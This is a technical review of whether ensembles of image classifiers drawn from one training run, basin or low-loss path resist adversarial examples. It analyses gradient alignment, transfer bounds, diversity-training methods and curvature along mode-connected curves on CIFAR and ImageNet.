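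Cycling the learning rate helps a single run explore, but the resulting networks are still less diverse than those from independent runs. Fort and colleagues compared three 50-epoch cycles of one ResNet-18 run with separate runs, and the separate runs were significantly more diverse on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Networks from fast geometric ensembling, which also cycles the learning rate, were likewise less diverse than independently trained ones.

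### Ensembles confined to one basin

A basin is a region of weight space in which the straight line between any two trained networks has low loss. Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, asked how good an ensemble can be if all its members lie in one. They built ensembles of five ResNet-20 networks in several ways:

- **Independent:** train five networks from different random starts.
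- **Sequential:** train one network, then continue at a constant learning rate and save a copy at regular intervals.
- **Branched:** train one network for a while, make five copies, and train each copy with the images in a different order.
- **Distilled:** branch in the same way, but train each copy mainly to reproduce the outputs of one independently trained network.

To measure connectedness, they averaged the members' weights in random proportions and subtracted the members' average accuracy from the merged network's accuracy. A score near zero or above means the members share a basin. The first three ensembles received the same total amount of training, but the distilled one also needed the independent networks as teachers.

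| Ensemble | Connectedness, CIFAR-100 (points) | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Tiny ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | −68.2 | 94.4% | 78.2% | 62.9% |
| Sequential | +3.3 | 94.0% | 75.0% | 58.4% |
| Branched | +0.9 | 94.2% | 75.9% | 59.8% |
| Distilled | +0.4 | 94.5% | 77.6% | 62.6% |

The differences were small on CIFAR-10, but on the harder datasets the sequential and branched ensembles were two to five points less accurate than the independent one. The earlier the copies separate, the more diverse but less connected they become. On CIFAR-100, the branches reliably shared a basin only if they separated after about epoch 40. As connectedness rose, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the members fell.

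The distilled ensemble nearly matched the independent ensemble's accuracy. Lion and colleagues conclude that one basin contains enough functional diversity to rival an independent ensemble, although ordinary training doesn't find it. Their figures look less promising for a defender, who needs members that differ from one another. On CIFAR-100, combining independent networks raised accuracy by 4.7 points over the average member, compared with 2.4 points for branched networks and 2.2 for distilled ones. The distilled ensemble came close largely because its members were individually more accurate, at 75.3% against 73.4% for the independent networks. Distillation itself partly explains why its gain was small, since distilling the independent networks in the same way reduced their gain to 3.2 points, but that is still a point more than the connected distilled ensemble gained.

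Vision transformers showed a clearer gap. On Tiny ImageNet, the distilled ensemble reached 42.3% and the independent one 44.1%.

These results are compatible with those of Fort and colleagues, whose samples all started from, or close to, a finished network. Lion and colleagues branched much earlier, when training could still take the copies in different directions. A shared trained starting point also keeps networks similar in fine-tuning. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights ended in the same basin, with similar features and mistakes, while networks trained from random starts differed in both.

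A curve between two independently trained networks isn't confined to one basin, because the straight line between them has high loss. The limits Lion and colleagues found apply more directly to copies from a single run and to networks on a learned line. A penalty on similar weights, like the one Wortsman and colleagues use, can restore some of the lost diversity.

### Mixed features on straight paths

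Sharing a basin also restricts what the networks between two members can contribute. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* describes a property called layerwise linear feature connectivity. If fₗ(w) stands for the activations of layer l in a network with weights w, then for every layer and every α between 0 and 1,

c · fₗ(α · w₁ + (1 − α) · w₂) = α · fₗ(w₁) + (1 − α) · fₗ(w₂)

where c is a positive scaling factor, usually close to 1. In words, mixing the weights of two networks produces the same activations, up to scale, as mixing their activations.

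The experiments covered MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with several architectures. Some pairs of networks had branched from one run, and others were independent networks whose neurons the researchers had reordered. At α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the in-between network's activations pointed in almost exactly the same direction as the mixture of the endpoints' activations in nearly every layer. The endpoints' activations did not align this closely with each other, so the result isn't just due to the two networks being identical.

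Two conditions are enough to explain it. Let W₁ and W₂ be the weights of the same layer in the two networks, and H₁ and H₂ the activations that enter it. The in-between network multiplies mixed weights by mixed activations, which normally produces the cross terms W₁H₂ and W₂H₁. These terms drop out if

W₁H₁ + W₂H₂ = W₁H₂ + W₂H₁

because the product then simplifies:

(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂)(αH₁ + (1 − α)H₂) = αW₁H₁ + (1 − α)W₂H₂

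The other condition is that applying the ReLU that follows to a mixture must give the same result as mixing the two ReLU outputs. This holds for a neuron when its input has the same sign in both networks. If the inputs are 2 and −2, applying ReLU to their average gives 0, while averaging the two ReLU outputs gives 1. If both conditions hold in every layer, the mixture carries through from the first layer to the last.

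In measurements, connected networks came close to satisfying both conditions. This suggests that mostly the same neurons are active in both networks on the same images, even though their activations differ. The condition on the weights is equivalent to W₁(H₁ − H₂) = W₂(H₁ − H₂), so when it holds, the next layer of either network responds in the same way to the difference between their activations. The early layers of one network even work when joined directly to the later layers of the other, without the trained linear layer that Csiszárik and colleagues needed.

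The output scores follow the same rule, so a network between two connected endpoints adds almost nothing to an ensemble that already contains both. The same is true of the very wide networks of Ito and colleagues. The experiments used ordinary test images, so they did not test the rule on perturbed ones. If it also held there, any image that fooled both endpoints into the same wrong label would fool every network between them.

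CKA can hide this redundancy. In the example with cats and dogs, an equal mixture of the species neuron and the colour neuron has the values 1, 0, 0, −1, and its CKA with either original is 0.5. A defender who looked only at that score might mistake the mixture for a substantially new representation, although it adds no information to the two originals.

The experiments covered only straight paths between branched or reordered networks, not the polygonal chains of Garipov and colleagues, but each half of such a chain is also a straight line with low loss. If the property holds there too, a chain provides three distinct representations, at its two ends and its bend, and every other network's representation is a mixture of two of these. That would fit the earlier finding that 50 networks from one chain had about the same ensemble error as three independent networks.

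### Diversity at the corners of a basin

Networks joined by a straight low-loss path can still differ in which training images they classify correctly. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, branched many copies from one training run and found low loss throughout the region between them, not just on the lines joining pairs. When the networks hadn't fitted the training data perfectly, the share of training images that every copy in a region classified correctly was well below the copies' average accuracy. The share that all copies across several such regions classified correctly was lower still.

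Yunis takes this as evidence that networks in one region do not compute similar functions. But the count probably overstates the difference, because it can only fall as more networks are included. Ten networks with 90% accuracy and unrelated mistakes would all be right on only 35% of images, although any two would both be right on 81%. Comparing several regions also adds networks, which accounts for some of the further drop. Measuring how often pairs of networks disagree would be a fairer test.

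In the thesis, Yunis also found that networks joined by a low-loss straight line shared a few top singular vectors, the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. When Yunis perturbed training enough to destroy the connection, this agreement disappeared too. Networks in one basin thus seem to share their strongest directions and differ mainly in the weaker ones.

### Training networks to differ

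A defender might try to increase diversity directly by penalising similar activations. Yunis tested this on ensembles of separately trained networks rather than samples from a path. The first network trains normally. For each later one, every batch of images also goes through a randomly chosen earlier network, and the trainer adds the average CKA between the two networks' middle layers to the loss:

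task loss + γ · CKA

The number γ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the image experiment, Yunis trained ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet at reduced resolution, then trained a linear classifier on their features to label CIFAR-100 images. The classifier reached 29.8% accuracy with features from an ordinary ensemble with different random starts, 35.7% with features from the low-CKA ensemble, and 25.1% with features from a single network four times as wide. The CKA penalty made the networks extract information that ordinarily trained networks did not.

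An alternative that acted on the weights had much less effect. Yunis barred each new network from using the strongest singular vectors of the earlier ones. This worked on a toy dataset, where it forced later networks to use a harder feature that the first had ignored. On ImageNet, the ensemble's accuracy was 30.4%, barely above that of an ordinary ensemble, and CKA between the members was about as high as before. Yunis suspects the networks found the same features again in a different arrangement. This is a reason for defenders to be cautious about penalties that only push weights apart.

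The CKA penalty did not help in language modelling. Yunis trained ensembles of six small transformers on children's stories and tested them on Simple English Wikipedia. The ordinary ensemble had a loss of 7.68 and the low-CKA ensemble 7.69. Four variants of the penalty gave losses between 7.69 and 7.72. Penalizing similar outputs and giving extra weight to words that earlier networks had predicted poorly also brought no significant improvement.

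Yunis's explanation is that the language models lowered the CKA between their activations, but the CKA between the gradients of their task loss stayed high. In the image experiment, the penalty also changed the gradients. The language models had apparently rearranged their activations without changing how they made predictions, much like the rejoined ResNet of Csiszárik and colleagues. Most attacks follow gradients, so an ensemble with low activation CKA but similar gradients could be as easy to attack as an ordinary one.

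### Which samples differ most

In almost every comparison here, independently trained networks differ more from each other than networks from the same run or basin do. This supports building a path ensemble from the two ends and the middle of a curve. Further samples between these three points probably add little.

If the defender has enough compute for only one full training run, the ends of a line learned with a penalty on similar weights are a reasonable choice. Branches that separate early in training should differ more than branches that separate late. Copies saved near the end of a run take less compute but are more alike, though a cyclical learning rate helps them differ more. Small random changes to a finished network are the weakest option. When these changes were drawn from the diagonal normal distribution, the divergence on SVHN was less than a tenth of that between independent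 runs.

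## Why different input gradients reduce transfer, and by how much

Differences between networks in activations or predictions help a defender only if they limit what an attacker can do. Since most attacks follow the input gradient, the most direct way to compare two networks is to measure the angle between their gradients at the same image. For small perturbations, we can calculate from this angle how much protection it provides against an attacker who has one network and against one who has the whole ensemble.

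### Transfer between two networks

Let g_A and g_B be the input gradients of networks A and B at an image x, and suppose that both have length 1. Over a short enough distance, B's loss is nearly a straight slope:

L_B(x + δ) ≈ L_B(x) + g_B · δ

This is a first-order approximation, which ignores curvature. An attacker who has only network A and an ℓ2 budget of ε takes the step δ = ε · g_A, which raises A's loss by ε. The same step raises B's loss by

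ε · (g_A · g_B) = ε · c

where c is the cosine of the angle between the gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. At c = 0.2, B's loss rises a fifth as much as A's. At c = 0 it doesn't rise at all, and at negative values it falls.

If B's gradient has length ‖g_B‖ instead of 1, the rise is ε · ‖g_B‖ · c. Halving its length therefore reduces transfer as much as halving the cosine, and also weakens direct attacks on B. *Ensemble Adversarial Defense via Integration of Multiple Dispersed Low Curvature Models* (Zhao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) credits this first-order account to Demontis and colleagues, who linked transfer to the size and alignment of the gradients and to the variability of the loss landscape.

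An adversarial example made on A fools B only if it raises B's loss enough to change the label, but this can happen even when the cosine c between their gradients is small. Suppose a step of length 0.1 along B's own gradient is enough to fool B, and the attacker's budget is 0.5. A full step along A's gradient then fools B whenever c is at least 0.2. Ordinarily trained networks are often fooled by steps much smaller than the usual budgets, so adversarial examples can transfer between them even when their gradients point in quite different directions. A cosine of 0.2 is still about ten times what is typical for two random directions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images, which is about 0.02.

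### Attacks on the whole ensemble

A white-box attacker can follow the gradient of the ensemble's mean loss, which is the average of the members' gradients. Suppose there are M members, each with a gradient of length 1, and every pair has the same cosine c. The squared length of the average contains M products of a gradient with itself, each equal to 1, and M(M − 1) products of two different gradients, each equal to c:

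‖average gradient‖² = [M + M(M − 1)c] / M² = (1 + (M − 1)c) / M

The best step follows this average, and it raises the mean loss by

ε · √((1 + (M − 1)c) / M)

By symmetry, every member's loss rises by this amount. For five networks, the two attackers compare as follows.

| Cosine c | Attack on one member: rise in each other member's loss | Attack on all five: rise in the mean loss |
|---|---|---|
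| 0.8 | 0.80ε | 0.92ε |
| 0.2 | 0.20ε | 0.60ε |
| 0 | 0 | 0.45ε |

Perpendicular gradients stop transfer to first order, but they only about halve the effect of a direct white-box attack. The attacker needs 2.24 times the budget to do the same damage as against a single network. This helps, but not enough to protect an ensemble whose members each fail at a tenth of the attacker's budget.

Adding networks reduces the rise slowly. With perpendicular gradients the rise is ε/√M, so going from five networks to 20 only halves it. If c is above zero, the rise never falls below ε · √c, however many networks the defender adds. At c = 0.2 this limit is 0.45ε, so an unlimited number of such networks resists a direct attack no better than five with perpendicular gradients.

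If the five networks vote, the attacker doesn't need to fool them all, because three votes for the same wrong label are enough. An attack on three networks with perpendicular gradients raises the loss of each by 0.58ε.

The choice of norm also matters. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the table is still a fair guide if all the networks respond to the same pixels with unrelated signs. It is not a fair guide if each network relies on different pixels, as in the earlier example of two classifiers that each use half of an image, because the attacker can still perturb every network's pixels at full strength even though the gradients are perpendicular.

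### When every network has the same loss

Suppose all the networks on a path had the same loss at every point in a small neighbourhood around an image. A gradient depends only on the values of the loss near the point, so these networks would have equal input gradients at the image. The cosine between any two of these gradients would be 1, and any perturbation within the neighbourhood would change all the networks' losses equally. Transfer would be complete, and the ensemble would be as easy to attack as one network.

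Low-loss paths avoid this extreme because they are trained to keep the loss low only on the training images. Two functions can agree at a point and have different slopes there, as the lines y = x and y = −x do at zero. Any diversity that helps against an attacker must therefore lie in how the networks respond to perturbed images they never trained on.

Generalising well limits how much two networks' gradients can differ. A slight change in brightness or position turns one natural image into another, and accurate networks should respond to such changes in similar ways. Each gradient has one part along these natural directions, which the networks share, and another part along directions that lead away from natural images. If the shared part makes up a fraction s of each gradient's squared length, and the remaining parts are perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the two gradients is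 s.

If a defender also kept the loss flat along the path on noisy images, the gradients could differ even less. However, a loss that stays near zero throughout a neighbourhood around an image has very little slope there, so the gradients would also shrink, which is protective in itself.

The same reasoning applies to straight low-loss segments, where a network halfway along has output scores close to a mixture of the endpoints' scores. If this also held throughout a neighbourhood of each image, the halfway network's gradient of the gap between two classes' scores would be the average of the endpoints' gradients. If those were perpendicular and equally long, the halfway gradient's cosine with each would be 0.71. Adding the halfway network to the ensemble would leave the average gradient unchanged, so the ensemble would be exactly as easy for a white-box attacker to attack as before.

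### Penalising aligned gradients

Instead of hoping for different gradients, a defender can train for them. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, train all the members together and add a penalty called the gradient alignment loss:

GAL = log Σ exp(cos(g_a, g_b)), summed over all pairs of members

The training loss is the members' average classification loss plus λ · GAL, with λ set to 0.5. Ideally, training would minimise the largest cosine between any two members' input gradients, but a maximum is hard to optimise because it depends on only one pair at a time, so GAL uses a sum of exponentials as a smooth substitute.

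The penalty is a rather loose approximation to the maximum cosine between gradients, and works more like an average. Five networks form ten pairs. If every pair has a cosine of 0.2, the penalty is 2.50. If one pair has identical gradients and the other nine pairs have perpendicular ones, it is 2.46. The penalty is therefore lower for an ensemble with two members that fail together than for one in which all the gradients are fairly different.

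The method needs two adjustments. ReLU units have zero slope for negative inputs, which leaves many zeros in the input gradient and makes the penalty less effective. Kariyappa and Qureshi therefore use leaky ReLU units, which keep a small slope there. They also add copies of the training images with random noise, so that the gradients differ around each image as well as at the image itself.

In the tests, the attacker built adversarial examples on a separate ensemble of five networks with the same design and training data. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the most successful of five attacks, with perturbation budgets measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

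| Ensemble of five | Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional networks | Ordinary | 85.1% | 8.8% | 2.8% |
| | With penalty | 82.4% | 35.0% | 5.6% |
| ResNet-20 | Ordinary | 88.9% | 8.6% | 3.2% |
| | With penalty | 84.0% | 50.0% | 11.7% |
| Mixed designs | Ordinary | 89.7% | 10.6% | 3.1% |
| | With penalty | 88.2% | 42.4% | 7.1% |

At a perturbation budget close to the common 8/255, the penalty made the ensembles far more accurate under transfer attacks but lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 to 4.9 points. At three times that budget, most of the benefit disappeared. This is plausible if the models' gradients pointed in more different directions but were not perpendicular, because a large enough step would then still raise every model's loss.

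Kariyappa and Qureshi tested only transfer attacks. In *To Tackle Adversarial Transferability*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) retested the penalty on an ensemble of three ResNet-20 networks, using both transfer attacks and attacks with full access to the ensemble. With ordinary training, PGD examples made against one member at ε = 0.02 fooled another about 90% of the time. The penalty lowered this to between 36% and 75%, depending on the pair. But AutoAttack, with full access to the whole ensemble, still reduced its accuracy to zero, even at ε = 0.01.

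### Curvature and the limits of gradient similarity

The first-order approximation can also fail for transfer attacks, because gradients change as the attacker moves away from the image. Suppose an image has two input values, u and v, both starting at zero. Network A's loss rises by u and network B's by v + ku²/2. The gradients are perpendicular at the starting point, so the approximation predicts no transfer from A to B. But a step of length ε along u raises B's loss by kε²/2. If ε = 0.5 and k = 4, this is 0.5, the same as the rise in A's loss.

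*TRS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives bounds on the probability of transfer that include this effect. A network is β-smooth if its input gradient changes by at most β times the distance the input moves, so a small β means low curvature. The upper bound is for targeted attacks, where the attacker wants both networks to give the same wrong label t. It assumes that both networks are β-smooth and that no input gradient is longer than B. It also uses S, the largest cosine between the two networks' gradients at any input and for any label, and ℓ_min, the smallest loss that either network has for label t on a clean image.

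The bound follows in four steps:

1. A perturbation can't line up well with two different gradients at once. Its cosine with at least one of them is no more than √((1 + S)/2), which is the ensemble formula above with M = 2. The perturbation therefore lowers that network's loss for label t by at most εB√((1 + S)/2) + βε²/2.
2. It raises the same network's loss for the correct label by at most εB + βε²/2.
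3. The network gives label t only if its loss for t becomes the smaller of the two. Its loss for the correct label must therefore already have been at least D = ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² before the attack.
4. If the average clean loss is ξ, at most a share ξ/D of images can have a loss that high.

Either network could be the poorly aligned one, so the two shares add up:

probability of transfer ≤ (ξ_A + ξ_B) / D

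The bound applies only when D is positive. It must also exclude images whose true class is t, because including them would make ℓ_min close to zero.

An example with invented numbers shows which terms matter. Suppose each network has an average clean loss of 0.05, with ℓ_min = 4, εB = 1 and no curvature. The bound is 5.0% if the gradients are identical and 4.4% if they are perpendicular. If the curvature term βε² is 2 instead, the bound rises to 34% for perpendicular gradients and no longer applies for identical ones. Gradient diversity therefore contributes little to the guarantee, most of which comes from short gradients and low curvature, which make both networks hard to fool.

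Yang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on transfer, roughly of the form C − k√(1 − S′), where S′ is the smallest cosine between the networks' gradients at any input and C and k are positive. If the other terms are favourable, the bound therefore guarantees some transfer between networks whose gradients are similar everywhere. The two bounds are closer together for smoother networks, so gradient similarity predicts transfer better for those networks.

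Their training method, also called TRS, penalises the absolute value of the cosine between each pair of networks' gradients and the largest gradient lengths that PGD can find near each training image. They use the absolute value because a plain cosine penalty rewards opposite gradients. They prefer perpendicular gradients, since networks with opposite gradients contradict each other. To see what each part of the penalty contributes, they also trained ensembles with weaker versions of it. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker targets the whole ensemble.

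| Penalty | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine only | 56.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cosine and gradient length at the image | 35.8% | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| Cosine and largest gradient length nearby (TRS) | 44.2% | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The cosine penalty alone gave the best result under FGSM, which uses the gradient at the original image, and the worst under PGD, which recomputes the gradient at each step. This suggests the penalty changed the gradients at the training images without making the networks much safer near those images. Yang and colleagues take the zeros in the table as confirmation that low gradient similarity doesn't guarantee low transfer. But these are direct attacks, which can succeed even when transfer is low, so the table is only indirect evidence for that claim.

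Zhao and colleagues measured transfer directly in ensembles of three networks. They trained the ensembles in three ways: with ordinary training, with an earlier method that spreads the members' gradients apart, and with their own method, which penalises curvature and spreads apart the members' second-order gradients (how each gradient changes over a short step). The percentages below are the average rates at which PGD examples made against one member fooled another.

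| Dataset and budget | Ordinary | Dispersed gradients | Low curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.01 | 42% | 51% | 22% |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 0.04 | 80% | 89% | 73% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 0.01 | 30% | 20% | 22% |
| Tiny ImageNet, ε = 0.04 | 77% | 81% | 74% |

Dispersing the gradients reduced transfer in one of these four cases, the smaller budget on Tiny ImageNet, and increased it in the other three. The low-curvature method reduced transfer in all four, though only slightly at the larger budget.

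Part of that reduction probably comes from low curvature rather than diversity. A network with low curvature is harder to fool with any attack, so fewer adversarial examples transfer to it from other networks. A further test by Zhao and colleagues supports this reading. Under a direct PGD attack on CIFAR-100 at ε = 0.01, the ordinary ensemble kept 17.2% accuracy, an ensemble trained with only the dispersal part of their penalty kept 21.6%, and one trained with the full penalty kept 64.5%.

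### What predicts transfer in practice

In the most useful large comparison, *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022), Hwang, Han and colleagues measured transfer between 69 ImageNet classifiers. They chose networks with between 79% and 83% accuracy to avoid confusing diversity with accuracy. For each pair, they took images that both networks classified correctly, attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255, and tested the resulting images on the other. Their similarity score is the natural logarithm of the percentage that transferred, averaged over the two directions. Its maximum, 4.6, means that every example transferred.

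They also compared many copies of ResNet-50 and of the small vision transformer ViT-S, where copies of the same design differed only in their training. Each row of the table includes the differences in the rows above it, so networks from different training regimes also had different random starts and settings. The percentages in the table are typical values rather than exact averages, because the scores were averaged as logarithms and then converted back.

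| What differs between the networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 69% | 67% |
| Settings such as learning rate and weight decay | 57% | 68% |
| Training regime, such as data augmentation or self-supervision | 26% | 31% |

The typical transfer rate across all 69 designs was 15%. The basic type of architecture, such as convolutional network or transformer, predicted transfer best, followed by features such as the design of the first layer.

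This result is unfavourable for path ensembles, because all networks on a path lie in the same weight space and so share an architecture. The endpoints usually differ only in their random start, which puts them in the first row of the table, and the networks between them are probably even more alike. A defender might do better by training the two endpoints under different regimes before looking for a curve between them. Curve finding doesn't require the endpoints to share a training recipe, but the bend still has to be trained on a particular loss, which might pull the middle of the curve towards one regime.

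The ranking of pairs doesn't depend much on the attack. On eight of the networks, scores from PGD and AutoAttack had a 0.98 correlation. But Wang and colleagues found that the absolute rates can be much higher under attacks designed for transfer.

Accuracy gains on clean images predict transfer much less well. Over all 2,346 pairs, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.32 between similarity and the improvement from combining the two networks. More diverse pairs gained more on average, but similarity explains only about a tenth of the variation. So the members of a path ensemble that does well on clean images may still share most of their adversarial examples.

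### Giving each network different weaknesses

Zhang and colleagues change the training data instead of comparing gradients. They start from the idea that a network relies partly on non-robust features, which are patterns that help it predict labels but that a small perturbation can alter. An attack that makes a network label cats as dogs exploits different features from one that makes it label cats as ships. Ten classes give 90 such pairs of original and target class, and each network can be left vulnerable to attacks on some pairs as long as no pair is a weakness of most of the networks.

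Their method prepares the training data as follows:

1. Divide the images of each class into equal groups, one for each wrong class.
2. Perturb each image towards its assigned wrong class, using a small pre-trained network.
3. Split the original and the perturbed image into frequencies with a Fourier transform. Keep the strong frequencies of the original, which carry most of its recognisable content, and take the weak ones from the perturbed image.
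4. Keep the correct label, and add each group of altered images to the training sets of more than half of the networks.

With three networks, each is left weak in 30 of the 90 directions, with no overlap between networks. The networks then train separately, which takes less memory than methods that compare gradients during training. The best version, FDT-hybrid, also replaces the weakest frequencies with random noise.

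Zhang and colleagues compared the result with other ensemble defences: GAL, TRS, ADP and DVERGE. ADP trains members to spread their probabilities differently over the wrong classes, and DVERGE is close to adversarial training between the members. The table leaves out TRS because they give no AutoAttack result for it on CIFAR-10. Each ensemble has three ResNet-20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and is attacked at ε = 0.02.

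| Training | Average transfer between members, PGD | Ensemble accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 55% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 52% | 0.0% |
| FDT-hybrid | 35% | 19.4% |
| DVERGE | 27% | 13.7% |

Of these four ensembles, the two with the least transfer were also the only ones to withstand the direct attack. Less transfer didn't always mean higher accuracy, though, since DVERGE had less transfer than FDT-hybrid but lower accuracy. PGD fooled nearly every member on nearly every image when it targeted that member directly, just as it does with ordinary networks, so the ensembles' remaining accuracy came from combining networks with different weaknesses. This is good evidence that diversity can provide some robustness even against a white-box attacker, as the first-order formula predicts.

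The AutoAttack figures may be off by a few points. At ε = 0.01, FDT-hybrid kept 51.6% accuracy under AutoAttack but 48.5% under plain PGD, although AutoAttack should be the stronger attack. The same reversal appears for DVERGE.

Adding networks brought diminishing returns. Accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 0.02 rose from 19.4% with three networks to 25.4% with five and 27.3% with eight, but only to 28.9% with twenty. The formula predicts this levelling off when the gradients are not quite perpendicular.

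Ensembles compare less favourably with adversarial training. At the standard perturbation limit of 8/255, an ensemble of eight large networks trained with FDT-hybrid kept 34.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a recent adversarially trained model kept 55.7%. The ensemble was more accurate on clean images, at 93.7% against 86.2%. Its diversity came from altered training data, and networks sampled along a path between two networks trained on the same images lack that source of diversity.

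### What activations reveal about gradients

Defenders often judge diversity by comparing internal activations, for example with CKA. How much this reveals about gradients follows from the chain rule. If h is the activation vector of some layer, the input gradient is

g = Jᵀ · v

where J describes how the activations change when the image changes, and v describes how the loss changes when the activations change. CKA uses neither. It compares only the values of h on a fixed set of images.

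Two networks can therefore have dissimilar activations and identical gradients. Take a network and multiply the activations of one layer by an invertible matrix Q, then adjust the next layer to undo the change. The first factor becomes QJ and the second (Qᵀ)⁻¹v, so the new gradient is

(QJ)ᵀ · (Qᵀ)⁻¹v = Jᵀ · Qᵀ · (Qᵀ)⁻¹ · v = Jᵀ · v

which is the old one. If Q stretches some directions more than others, CKA can fall a long way, but every adversarial example for one network still fools the other. The linear layer that Csiszárik and colleagues trained to lower CKA rearranged activations in much this way.

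Two networks with the same activations can still have different input gradients. Their later layers can process those activations differently, which changes v. Their activations can also match on every test image but respond differently to small perturbations, which changes J.

Low activation similarity is thus a reason to test for gradient diversity, but weak evidence of it. In Yunis's language models, a penalty on similar activations left the gradients similar. A defender can check a particular ensemble by computing and comparing its members' gradients, which takes one backward pass per network and image. Because curvature changes the gradients away from the clean images, the comparison should also include points throughout the perturbation budget. Measuring transfer between the members with a strong attack is a better test, since the result reflects the angle between the gradients, their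 lengths and the curvature together.

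## Tests on paths between ordinarily trained networks

Few researchers have measured how well adversarial examples transfer between networks from a low-loss path. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, come closest to doing so. They attacked networks along a path one at a time, then combined networks from such a path into an ensemble. Zhao, Ding and colleagues, who trained the low-curvature ensembles, are a different group.

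### The robustness barrier

Zhao and colleagues trained two VGG networks normally on CIFAR-10, reaching 88% and 86% test accuracy, and joined them with a quadratic Bézier curve. They trained the curve's middle control point for 100 epochs on the full training set, using only clean images. They then took nine networks from the curve, at t = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, and ran ten steps of PGD against each at ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Each attack used the gradients of the network it targeted, so this part of the study measured how easily each network can be fooled directly, not whether adversarial examples transfer between networks.

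The loss on clean images stayed flat along the curve, as in earlier work on mode connectivity. The loss on adversarial examples, which Zhao and colleagues call the robustness loss, rose and then fell between the two ends. A robustness barrier is a rise like this in the robustness loss while the clean loss stays flat.

They repeated the test on two more curves, one from an ordinary network to an adversarially trained one and one between two adversarially trained networks, and again trained the bend only on clean images. Both curves had a more pronounced barrier than the one between ordinary networks. On CIFAR-100 they tested only the first two kinds of curve and found a barrier on each. Wang, Li and Liu (2023), in *Robust Mode Connectivity-Oriented Adversarial Defense*, later saw the same problem between two adversarially trained networks, but training the bend on adversarial examples can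 remove it.

Zhao and colleagues interpret the barrier between an ordinary and an adversarially trained network as geometric evidence that robustness always involves a trade-off. A simpler explanation is that the bend is trained only on clean images, so nothing in its training rewards robustness. Halfway along the curve, the bend makes up half of the mix of weights.

Another experiment in the same paper supports this explanation. Both endpoints contained a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network give a label of the attacker's choice whenever a small pattern appears in the image. In both networks, the pattern worked on at least 98% of images. Zhao and colleagues then trained a curve between them on 2,500 clean images. At t = 0.1, the pattern worked on only 1.1% of images, and clean accuracy was 88%. Training on clean images seems to remove properties that aren't needed for a low clean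 loss, including backdoors and robustness. But this training also makes ordinary networks vulnerable to adversarial examples, so there is no reason to expect a curve trained this way to avoid that weakness.

For a defender with two ordinary networks, the barrier matters less than it might seem, because the higher loss in the middle may reflect more confident mistakes rather than many additional ones. PGD at this budget already fools an ordinary network on most images, and cross-entropy loss has no upper limit, so it can keep rising after a network mislabels an image. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6, and one that gives it 0.01% has a loss of 9.2, but both mislabel the image. The middle networks are still no more robust than the ends, so any benefit from adding them to an ensemble has to come from differences between the networks.

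### Curvature along the path

To explain the barrier, Zhao and colleagues measured how sharply each network's loss curves around an image. The input Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input values. It adds a curvature term to the first-order approximation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

where g is the input gradient. The largest eigenvalue of H, written λ_max, is the greatest curvature in any direction. A step of length ε in that direction raises the loss by ½ε²λ_max, on top of any rise from the slope. Doubling the budget doubles the contribution of the slope and quadruples that of the curvature.

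For a CIFAR-10 image, H has more than nine million entries, so Zhao and colleagues estimated λ_max without computing the whole matrix. They used power iteration, which starts with a random vector, then repeatedly multiplies it by H and rescales the result to length 1 until the estimate settles. Each multiplication requires only ordinary backpropagation.

Along each curve, λ_max had nearly the same shape as the robustness loss, and the two were highly correlated. λ_max didn't necessarily follow the error rate on adversarial examples, which fits the idea that the barrier depends partly on the networks' confidence.

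The correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it comes from a small number of networks on each curve and any two quantities that peak in the middle of a curve will correlate strongly. The length of the input gradient might also peak there, and it could then explain the barrier just as well as the curvature does.

### A proof that assumes too much

In their Proposition 1, Zhao and colleagues try to show that curvature alone determines how the robustness loss changes. They assume that the loss at a given image x is the same for every network on the path, that the second-order approximation holds, and that the gradient points almost exactly in the direction of greatest curvature. The proof compares two nearby networks on the path:

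1. The two networks have equal losses at x. Differentiating both sides with respect to x shows that their input gradients have equal length.
2. The attacker takes a step of length ε along each network's own gradient. This raises the loss by ε‖g‖ from the slope and ½ε²uᵀHu from the curvature, where u is the gradient rescaled to length 1.
3. Subtract one network's robustness loss from the other's. The clean losses and the slope terms cancel, so only the difference in curvature remains.
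4. If u points in the direction of greatest curvature, uᵀHu equals λ_max. The difference in robustness loss is then ½ε² times the difference in λ_max.

The weak point is the assumption of equal losses, which Zhao and colleagues base on the loss being flat along low-loss paths. A flat path only keeps the average loss over many images constant, so the loss on individual images can still change. Two images might have losses of 0.1 and 0.3 at one point on the path and 0.3 and 0.1 at another, averaging 0.2 at both. The label shifts along Fort and colleagues' path are changes of this kind.

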